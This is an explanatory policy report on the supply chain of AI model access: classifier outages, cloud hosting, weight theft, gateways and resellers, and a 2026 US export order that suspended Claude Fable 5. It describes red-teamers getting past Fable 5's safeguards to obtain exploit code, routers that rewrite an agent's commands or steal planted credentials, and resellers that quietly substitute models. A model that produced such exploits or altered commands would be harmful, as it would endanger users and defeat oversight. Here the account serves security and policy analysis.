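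Suppose a classifier is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If the service fails closed, the travel company's chatbot is down for that time, although almost none of its customers were asking anything dangerous. If it fails open, the provider sends unchecked answers during the outage, which gives attackers a reason to overload the classifier.

Microsoft's OpenAI service has let requests go ahead unfiltered when its content filter was down or took too long. An older edition of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from the period of GPT-4o, describes this behaviour for the filters covering hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The response still carried the status code for success, with a message elsewhere in it saying that the contents were not filtered. Developers who wanted to hold back unfiltered answers had to write code to check for this message. Microsoft may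 have changed the behaviour since.

Failing open is defensible for a filter that mostly catches offensive language, but I would not defend it for one that guards against help with biological weapons. A single harmful answer that the filter misses could matter far more than an hour's interruption.

Two-stage screening allows a compromise between the two. If only the second classifier failed, the service could refuse the requests the probe had flagged (about 5.5% of traffic in Anthropic's system) and answer the rest. A provider could also send requests to a weaker model or, unless the customer insists on a single region, to another region where the classifier still worked.

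Some differences are deliberate. Microsoft let every customer adjust how strict these filters were on most models, and let approved customers turn them off. Two companies could therefore call the same model in the same region and get different protection.

### Who can update or withdraw Claude?

Whoever operates a Claude service also controls when its software changes. On the Google-managed version, Google sets the rate limits and decides when to retire each model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* says customers of the Anthropic-managed version get every Claude model at launch, with inference still running on Google Cloud. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says Anthropic runs the Foundry service on either Microsoft's infrastructure or its own.

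| Service | Who operates it | What this means for changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first-party API | Anthropic | Anthropic decides when to update or retire a model |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | New models usually arrive on the same day as on the first-party API |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | New features follow AWS's release schedule |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google sets retirement dates, which may differ from Anthropic's |
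| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | All models are available at launch |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Models retire on the same schedule as on the first-party API |

Anthropic can replace a classifier or withdraw a model itself on the services it operates. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud company runs the software, so Anthropic probably has to supply the new version and wait for its partner to install it. Their contracts may require the partner to act quickly, but customers can't easily check. Google also sets its own retirement dates, so a model that Anthropic has retired elsewhere could remain in use there, with any weaknesses that led to its replacement.

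The choice of region can have a similar effect. On the Google-managed service, single-region endpoints offer only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. A customer who must stay in one region therefore misses any improvement in how well newer models resist misuse.

Operating the sites separately can limit how far a fault spreads. Two of the three faults in 2025 never reached Bedrock or Vertex AI. If every site had received the same faulty software at once, every customer could have been affected. Providers therefore have a good reason to install updates in stages, even though this leaves the sites inconsistent for a while. A sensible rule would be to install changes meant to make the model faster slowly, and to move quickly when repairing a safeguard that attackers are already getting past.

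Platforms also differ in what happens after a refusal. Neither Foundry nor the Google-managed service supports Anthropic's automatic switch to a replacement model when a classifier blocks a request. If the travel company moved its chatbot to either one, it would have to build the switch into its own software, or its customers would see more refusals.

Anthropic can monitor customers even when their text stays with a cloud company. For Foundry models hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure, where Anthropic can review it. Classifier scores and identifiers go to Anthropic's own systems, so Anthropic could compare a customer's scores on Foundry with those on its own API without moving any conversations.

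### Every copy of the weights

A thief who copies the weights escapes all these checks, whichever site the copy came from. If ten sites each had a 1% chance of a successful theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to leave a data centre at 10 gigabits a second but about nine days at 10 megabits a second, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

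When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes these limits, along with a requirement that two people authorise any access to the weights.

Sending answers takes far less bandwidth than sending model weights. At 80 tokens a second and roughly four bytes a token, one answer uses about 2.6 kilobits a second, so a 10-megabit connection could carry nearly 4,000 answers at once, ignoring network overhead. A large site serves many more people than that, so it would need a higher bandwidth limit for answers and checks that nothing else leaves by the same route.

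The limit also has to cover all the sites together, for the same reason as a limit on requests. Otherwise, a thief with access to five sites could take a different fifth of the weights from each and finish in less than two days. The provider also needs a fast and very well guarded way to send a new model to every region, or each launch would take nine days.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND tried to define how much protection model weights need. It set out five security levels, from stopping amateurs at level 1 to withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. It also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems. That advice conflicts with serving customers from many regions, since each additional site that runs the model needs a copy.

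The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to the companies that sign it. For the most capable models, it calls for a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored. A provider can easily compile this register for its own machines, but for Bedrock it has to rely on AWS to report where the copies are and who has accessed them.

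## What changes when access passes through a gateway or reseller?

A provider that offers its model through AWS has chosen AWS as a partner and knows that AWS handles the requests. A gateway chooses its own customers and usually sends all their requests to the provider under one account. Unofficial resellers do the same without permission, and the provider may not know they exist.

### Why developers use gateways

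Developers use gateways mainly for convenience. According to Marks (2026), they can use the gateway OpenRouter to reach any model through a single API, switch providers instantly, and fall back automatically on another when cost, speed or uptime gets worse. Sacra's *Provider squeeze threatens OpenRouter* reports that OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, with one bill for everything. OpenRouter adds roughly 5% to the price of inference, so the travel company would pay about $200 extra on a monthly bill of $4,000.

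Falling back on another host can prevent most outages. Suppose two companies host the same model, each is down 0.5% of the time (about 3.6 hours a month), and their failures are independent. Both are down together for only

0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%

of the time, or about a minute a month. The gateway can fail too, though. If it is down 0.1% of the time, the developer loses 43 minutes a month however many hosts stand behind it.

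Some companies install gateway software on their own machines, which keeps keys, logs and prompts away from a third party, but they still have to trust the software. Sacra's *Split LLM Gateway Control Planes* notes that attackers compromised LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, in March 2026. The attackers' code could read every request and response on the affected systems.

### What the provider no longer sees

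When a developer signs up directly, the provider knows whose account it is, roughly where the requests come from and its past activity. A gateway can hide all of this. The requests arrive from the gateway's servers, so a customer in Moscow looks the same to the provider as one in Madrid. If the provider bans a customer of the gateway, that person may open another account there.

A gateway can also split one person's activity among several providers. Suppose someone plans a break-in with 30 questions, and the gateway sends ten each to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ten questions may be too few to look suspicious, and only the gateway could put all 30 together.

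The gateway could attach a safety identifier to each customer's requests, but the provider has to trust that each identifier belongs to one person. This problem doesn't arise when customers give the gateway their own provider keys, because the provider can then see whose account each request belongs to.

When someone uses a stolen API key, the provider attributes the requests to the key's owner. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups where people share API access. Strangers used it to process 100 million tokens.

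### OpenAI's approval rule

Since 20 November 2026, under a rule published on 21 October, OpenAI has required prior review and approval for any service that "enables third parties to directly access OpenAI models". An application doesn't need approval "solely because" it uses a model to power its own features.

The clause sets no other requirements for approved services. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives more detail from OpenAI's announcement, which named model routers and AI gateways as examples. Approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address concerns and coordinate enforcement across their services. OpenAI said it wanted consistent safeguards wherever people use its models.

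Most developers can ignore the rule. An older edition of OpenAI's business terms gave customers the right to build the API into their own products and offer those products to end users, and the exception protects that arrangement. The boundary is less clear for products that do little more than pass messages to a model:

| Service | Does it need approval? |
|---|---|
| The travel company's booking chatbot | No |
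| A public gateway that sells access to OpenAI's models | Yes |
| A gateway that a company runs only for its own staff | Probably not, since employees aren't obviously third parties |
| A general chat app that lets users pick from a menu of models | Unclear |
| A gateway whose customers supply their own OpenAI keys | Unclear; the clause makes no exception for it |

A gateway could find it harder to coordinate enforcement with the model's developer than to get approved. If it catches someone writing malware with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would presumably want to know who it was and what they wrote. But the gateway may have promised that customer not to keep any prompts. It would then have to change the promise or build an alert system like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic are developing for their own customers.

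The policy names no approved services. It also doesn't set out the criteria for approval, or say how long a decision takes.

Anthropic also allows only authorised resellers, and they may not supply companies barred by Anthropic's regional and ownership rules. Both companies insist on choosing their intermediaries, but OpenAI's announcement focuses more on how intermediaries police their customers, while Anthropic's latest policy change focuses more on who those customers are.

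### Two million planted secrets

Between July and November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos, led by chief research officer HD Moore, tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. The team sent nearly two million prompts containing unique web links and fake credentials. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays an Ars Technica report, says each link or credential went into one request to one provider. If someone later opened the link or tried the credential, Moore knew which request had leaked.

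Moore found evidence that attackers had compromised at least three hosting companies. The attackers stole a couple of hundred keys to decoy AWS accounts, tried some within hours and then used them to make tens of thousands of requests to AWS. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock and added users so they could get back in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* adds that the hosts had processed the decoy prompts alongside real customers' requests, and that the attackers had almost certainly copied those requests too.

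Other leaks involved no break-in. Several resellers on an inference marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Moore identified some of them by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and checking which secrets in the requests were later used.

Privacy settings also failed to stop the planted links from being opened. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI company opened them in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR). Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* names the company as MiniMax. An opened link shows only that a system or person handled the text. But someone posted one of the links in a company's internal chat in China, and others received visits months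 after the only request that contained them. Both suggest that somebody had stored the prompts.

The test can't show how common leaks are, because a thief who copied a prompt without opening the link or using the key would have left no trace. The real number of leaks may be much higher.

OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three hosting companies, notified customers who might have been affected, and withdrew the ZDR label from 125 endpoints (each is one model at one host) until they pass new checks. It also plans to use Dragos's method permanently to check where hosts actually send requests. A gateway that offers ZDR is mostly passing on its hosts' promises, and until now its customers had little way to verify them.

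Press accounts disagree about whether anyone named the three companies. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* identify them as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Both rely on the technology site BleepingComputer, though ENTER.CO also lists OpenRouter's statement among its sources. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the removed companies. It agrees that Together AI, Phala and Novita had published disclosures of their own, which ENTER.CO summarises:

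| Company | Its account of what happened | Period | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that handled requests from OpenRouter | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
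| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own API | 28 May – 11 November | MiniMax models |

Novita describes a mistake rather than a break-in, so the three companies in the table may not be the three that Dragos found compromised. A fourth host, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models after an incident involving another company.

All the models in these disclosures are open-weight, so the disclosures don't show a leak from OpenAI's or Anthropic's own servers. Many small companies host open-weight models and compete on price, and a gateway can choose among them. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and a few large cloud companies serve GPT and Claude models, so fewer unknown hosts could receive prompts sent to those models. The gateway can still read every prompt, whichever model the customer chooses.

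Moore recommends running models on one's own machines for sensitive work or, failing that, buying directly from a major provider. Developers who stay with a gateway can choose the host instead of accepting the default, and keep live passwords out of prompts. They can also plant a few fake credentials and treat any use of them as a break-in.

### When the gateway changes the answer

A dishonest gateway can also alter what the model wrote. Encryption protects a request only as far as the next company in the chain, and each gateway has to read the text to pass it on. Altered text is especially dangerous for agents, which carry out the commands in the model's answer. If the model sends the travel company's agent a command to install a well-known software package, a gateway could replace the package's name with that of a malicious one. The altered command would still have the correct format, so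 the agent would run it.

The researchers whose work Help Net Security describes tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into commands. Another 17 cases, all among the free routers, involved the use of decoy AWS credentials that had passed through the service, and one router emptied a decoy cryptocurrency wallet. These are small shares (about 4% of the paid routers and 2% of the free ones inserted code), but requests may pass through several routers in turn, and the developer normally knows only the first. If each had a 2% chance of being malicious, the chance of meeting at least one in a chain of three would be

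1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

Short trials of a router don't give much protection. One router behaved normally for 50 requests before it started changing commands, and another targeted only sessions in which the agent acted without asking for approval.

Developers currently have no way to check that a command is the one the model produced. If the provider signed each answer with a private key, the developer's software could detect any change. But gateways often convert answers from different providers into a common format, and even that harmless conversion would break the signature unless the gateway also passed on the original answer.

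### Resellers that hide where the model comes from

Some resellers hide which company they send requests to. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. Shadow APIs sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini using their own keys or credits, ignore the provider's regional limits and don't publish their route to the model. This definition excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its hosts.

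The researchers first looked for shadow APIs in the published code of papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects with the same addresses, repeating the search until no new services appeared. They found 17 services in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

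Most of the people who wrote these papers worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer access. Zhang and colleagues are concerned that a paper may attribute its results to a model that didn't produce them, but they don't treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself. Customers also have little recourse, since anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

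Zhang and colleagues then tested three popular resellers in depth. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's official API but only about 37% through the resellers. The largest gap on any test was 47.21%, presumably in percentage points, since the medical gap was almost 47 points.

Safety results were also unreliable. The answers' harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. A researcher who tested a jailbreak through such a service could therefore report a weakness the official model doesn't have, or miss one it does have.

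### How to test which model an API serves

Asking a model for its name proves very little about which model a reseller is serving, because models often get their names wrong and the reseller can tell the model what to answer. Better methods compare the suspect service with the official API.

The simplest comparison uses exam questions. If the official model gets 84 out of 100 right and the suspect model gets 37, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the test would miss a substitute that scored 80, because a four-point gap could easily arise by chance with so few questions.

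Fingerprinting looks at how a model writes as well as whether it is right. Zhang and colleagues used a tool called LLMmap, and the basic procedure is as follows:

1. The tester sends carefully chosen questions to many known models, including the official version of the one on sale.
2. Software learns to turn each model's answers into a list of numbers, so that answers from the same model produce similar lists.
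3. The tester sends the same questions to the suspect service and measures how far its list is from each known model's.
4. The nearest known model is the likeliest match. If even that one is far away, the service may be running something that isn't in the collection.

The distance between two lists x and y is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to many dimensions:

d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

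The reported failure rate of 45.83% means that 11 of the 24 endpoints failed this test. Three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's, and the other ten had neither problem.

A failed test doesn't prove fraud, because a hidden instruction, different settings or an unstable server can also change a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore report evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they call it supporting evidence, not proof. They also don't extend the result to the 14 services they didn't test in depth.

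Passing a test doesn't prove that the model is genuine either, since a reseller can switch models at any time. If it sends a random 10% of requests to a cheaper model, all eight questions in a test would still reach the genuine model 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of the time. A statistical method called model equality testing handles this better. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the reseller and the official API, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than two sets from the official API would. With enough samples, this can reveal even partial substitution. However, the tester has to pay for the answers and needs access to the official API, which many customers of shadow APIs don't have.

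### Does the approval rule serve safety or OpenAI?

The best safety argument for OpenAI's rule is that the gateway may be the only company able to see a pattern of misuse, and without the rule it has little reason to look for one. Approval gives OpenAI a contact at the gateway when a request looks dangerous, and OpenAI can threaten to withdraw approval if the gateway doesn't respond.

The recent scandals support OpenAI's rule less than they seem to. Dragos found leaks mainly at hosting companies and marketplace resellers, and the disclosures that followed were about other companies' models. These cases are a good reason for gateways to check their hosts, but OpenAI's rule doesn't clearly require such checks for other companies' models. The study of malicious routers is more relevant, but someone who runs a router to steal credentials is unlikely to apply for approval.

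OpenAI therefore has to find unapproved services itself. It could use Dragos's method: buy access from a suspected reseller, send a unique phrase and see which account it arrives through. That would work well against resellers who use ordinary accounts. If the reseller was using a stolen key, OpenAI could cancel it, but the reseller would probably have others.

The commercial objection is that OpenAI now decides who may run gateways that sell its rivals' models alongside its own. Sacra had already identified this kind of dependence as OpenRouter's main risk, because OpenRouter's markup becomes hard to justify if the big AI companies restrict access or reward direct buying. OpenAI gets paid for the tokens a gateway's customers use, so it gains little from driving those sales away. It has more to gain from making it harder to switch, since a gateway's customer can often move to Claude by changing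 one line of code.

Small gateways can also reasonably complain about the cost of review. If a gateway's customers spend $100,000 a month, a 5% markup brings in $5,000, which may not pay for one full-time reviewer. At $50 million a month, the same markup brings in $2.5 million, enough for a team. OpenRouter may soon have even more resources. The Information's *The Briefing* reported in August that the payments company Stripe was taking it over.

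OpenAI could meet much of this objection without weakening the rule. It could exempt gateways whose customers use their own keys, because it can already identify and ban those customers directly. It could also publish its criteria, set a deadline for decisions and give reasons when it refuses. Until it does, a rejected gateway can't tell whether OpenAI turned it down for inadequate safeguards or for sending customers to Anthropic.

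## What happens when a government restricts API access?

Providers normally decide who may use their models, whether directly or through a gateway. One day in June 2026, the US government overruled Anthropic's decision about who could use two of its models, and by the end of that evening no customer anywhere could use either.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A legal commentary on Mondaq dates Mythos 5 to April, but it almost certainly refers to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

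On Thursday night, Amazon told government officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an unnamed source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

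Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. That was almost three hours after the deadline given in the phone call, which Anthropic's statement doesn't mention as a deadline. The Mondaq commentary describes the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the directive, but that doesn't fit a written order that arrived after the deadline.

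News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick gave no reason for it and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 p.m., while older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept working.

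### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, for a few organisations. Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first, not one week as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) states. Under the new terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the controls.

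The controls on both models ended on 30 June, according to Anthropic. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, so customers there may have waited longer.

S&P Global (2026) calls this a partial reversal, perhaps because it came with conditions. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

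### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Even verifying nationality would not have been enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that US export rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. A French engineer with permanent residence in the United States could use Fable 5, but a French colleague in the same office on a temporary work visa could not. Companies incorporated outside the United States also count as foreign persons.

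An API request contains nothing that separates the two engineers:

| What the provider may know | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The API key | Which organisation is responsible | Which employee or end user wrote the prompt |
| The payment method | Where the customer banks | The customer's citizenship; a foreign student in Boston can have an American card |
| The network address | Roughly where the developer's server is | Where the end user is, and what passport they hold |
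| The account holder's ID | One person's nationality | That person's right to live in the US, and everyone else who uses the account |

Suppose the travel company's server is in Virginia, it pays with an American card, and its owner has shown Anthropic a US passport. A Canadian customer opens the chatbot in Chicago. The answer goes to a foreign person, although everything Anthropic can see suggests an American user. To comply, the company would have to check every traveller's citizenship or immigration status and attach the result to each request, and Anthropic would have to trust that the result was correct.

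Guessing which users were foreign persons would not have worked either. If foreign persons sent 10 million requests a day and a filter caught 99% of them, 100,000 would still get through, each a possible violation. A restriction by country is technically simpler, as ISACA notes, because a network address gives some evidence of location.

Automated requests are even harder to handle. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the rule could apply to internal tools, agents and any system that routes prompts to a controlled model. A foreign contractor might use Fable 5 unknowingly if a program automatically switched to the newest model. Customers therefore had to check their model names and fallback settings as well as their staff lists.

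Anthropic might have kept serving American companies that promised to exclude foreign staff, but that would have been hard for the companies. If 10% of a firm's employees are foreign persons, a randomly chosen team of 20 has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of including at least one.

The second letter approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees, which avoided the problem. An API provider can enforce that rule easily because each key is already linked to an organisation.

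### Was the danger serious enough?

Lutnick's first letter did not explain the danger, so the government's case comes mostly from officials' later statements. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm.

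Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a post by the presidential adviser David Sacks, who said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and Amodei had declined. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

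Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

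This evidence makes the order look disproportionate, though Anthropic ran the tests and chose the outside reader. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the stronger reason for concern. According to Wheatley, its red-team lead said on 9 June that his team had extracted malicious answers within a few hours. After two more days of testing, their jailbreak sometimes let an agent take several harmful steps in a row. Wheatley suggests this work may have prompted the order, but Anthropic's later account points to Amazon's report.

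The written order did not match the danger, because it left Americans free to use Fable 5. If a jailbreak made the model too dangerous to use, an American criminal could have exploited it as easily as a Canadian one. The order probably covered only foreigners because the government chose to use export controls, which govern what leaves the country or reaches foreign persons. Anthropic switched the model off for everyone, which the written order did not require but officials had demanded by phone earlier that day.

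Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also causes the extra false alarms that programmers noticed in July. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's tests are right, but probably high on ease of use. Even a rough scale would have let the two sides argue about something more specific than whether Anthropic was being serious.

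Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It objected that the standard applied in June would halt nearly all new frontier releases, because no company can prevent every narrow jailbreak.

Members of Congress also objected to the procedure. In a letter to the Commerce Department that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published on 18 June, they said the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls. Kessler told the House committee that letters imposing such controls don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. I find the lack of sign-off hard to defend for an order with worldwide effect, though a real emergency might justify acting first and consulting within days.

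### Is an answer an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Earlier letters covered goods such as Nvidia's chips. Tech Policy Press points out that export law developed around separate transfers of an identifiable item. Shipping a chip is a single transfer, but thousands of people may be using a model at any moment.

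The hardest legal question is whether API access for foreign persons inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to their home countries. It can count only if the company releases controlled technology to them. A piece in the Harvard Law Review argues that answering a prompt probably isn't a release, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to technology is not a release.

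The Harvard essay argues that a model's answer shouldn't count as a release of the model, even though the government could object that customers can extract the model's abilities through distillation. The essay compares answers to object code, which a compiler produces from source code for a computer to run. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

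In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's claim to legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He has also suggested that individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. That could cover detailed instructions for making a restricted component, but hardly a reply about a delayed flight. The letter, however, named the models and not any type of answer.

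The argument about answers doesn't apply to the weights, because copying them to a data centre in Frankfurt transfers the technology itself. Even if a court decided that foreigners may send prompts to a model in Virginia, the government might still be able to stop Anthropic from installing that model abroad.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, filed a lawsuit on 23 June that challenges the government's reading of "release".

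### GPT-5.6 and the approved list

The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was much easier to apply. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released the model to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked OpenAI for this limit. The restrictions ended in July.

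| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Form | Order with threatened penalties | Request |
| Who could use the model | In practice, nobody | Approved customers |
| Effect on existing products | Requests stopped working | None, because customers had not yet built on it |

OpenAI only had to switch the model on for certain accounts, as it does in its trusted access programme. Other customers had to wait, but they didn't lose a service they already used. The approved customers gained a head start over their competitors. Axios reports that OpenAI called the government's reviews unsustainable.

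An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early use. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that route. A company that has watched a rival lose its best model overnight may not feel free to decline. In June, Axios quoted one person familiar with the matter who called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

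A review before release is still the better of the two methods. It gives the government time to test the safeguards, and if it says no, nobody's product breaks. But a voluntary process without published criteria gives a company no clear way to contest a delay.

### What customers abroad lost

Most customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or to another company's model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The same order would have done far more damage if thousands of products had been using the model for a year.

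Some users still had reason to complain. Legion says the loss of access significantly affected its Canadian teams. Axios reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of allies who had been using the models, although nobody had accused them of wrongdoing. When access to Mythos 5 resumed on 26 June, American organisations got it first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

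Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, concludes that allied governments that build their operations on American models become dependent on decisions in Washington. Adding a second American supplier doesn't solve this, because the US government can restrict both. A British hospital with accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic is well protected against a technical failure at either company, but much less protected against a US export order.

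The shutdown may also have a lasting effect on privacy. Mondaq's commentary reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the directive. If providers start checking ordinary users' immigration status, they will hold sensitive records about millions of people in case a government introduces such a rule again.

### What the EU can require

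Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the Act, offering a model through an API counts as putting it on the European market, so the rules also apply to American providers with European customers. Providers must document their models and give developers enough information to build on them safely. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

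The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, either through the API or by requesting deeper access, such as to the source code. It can order a provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model in Europe or require the provider to withdraw it. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider could apply a European restriction much more easily than the June directive, because the European restriction would depend on the market rather than the user's nationality. Anthropic could remove a model from European accounts and endpoints while leaving it available in the US. Some people would get round this with a foreign account, but the provider would at least have billing and network addresses to check.

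The Act also sets out the Commission's powers, the penalties, and a provider's right to be heard before the Commission acts. This is closer to the process Anthropic says it wants, but a slower procedure would be a disadvantage if a model were already causing serious harm. The Act doesn't require providers to verify the identity of every API customer.

### American proposals on customers and computing

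US sanctions already forbid some dealings with particular countries, companies and people. Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services. A provider therefore has a legal reason, as well as its own regional policy, to check who pays for an account.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would require companies renting out computing power to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain uses of their machines to train large AI models. More than a year later, the department had not issued a final rule, so the proposal was not binding. The proposal concerns customers who rent machines to run software of their choice, so it doesn't clearly cover someone who only sends prompts to Claude.

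The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the restrictions don't clearly apply when a Chinese company rents the same chips through the cloud. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act to address this. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the policy institute IAPS, explains that the bill would confirm the Commerce Department's authority over such remote access. The House passed a version in January 2026. IAPS considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow and recommends expanding it.

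The bill's effect on model APIs would depend on that definition. A customer who rents a thousand chips can train a model on them, whereas a customer who sends Claude a prompt uses a small share of a chip for a few seconds and can't choose what runs on it. A law that treated the two alike could require a licence for an ordinary chatbot.

US policy on the chips themselves has also been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that in January the government reopened a path for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China while congressional support grew for limits on renting advanced chips remotely.

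None of these identity checks would have made the June directive workable, because they establish who holds the account, whereas the directive depended on who was using the model.

### Where the data goes and who may ask

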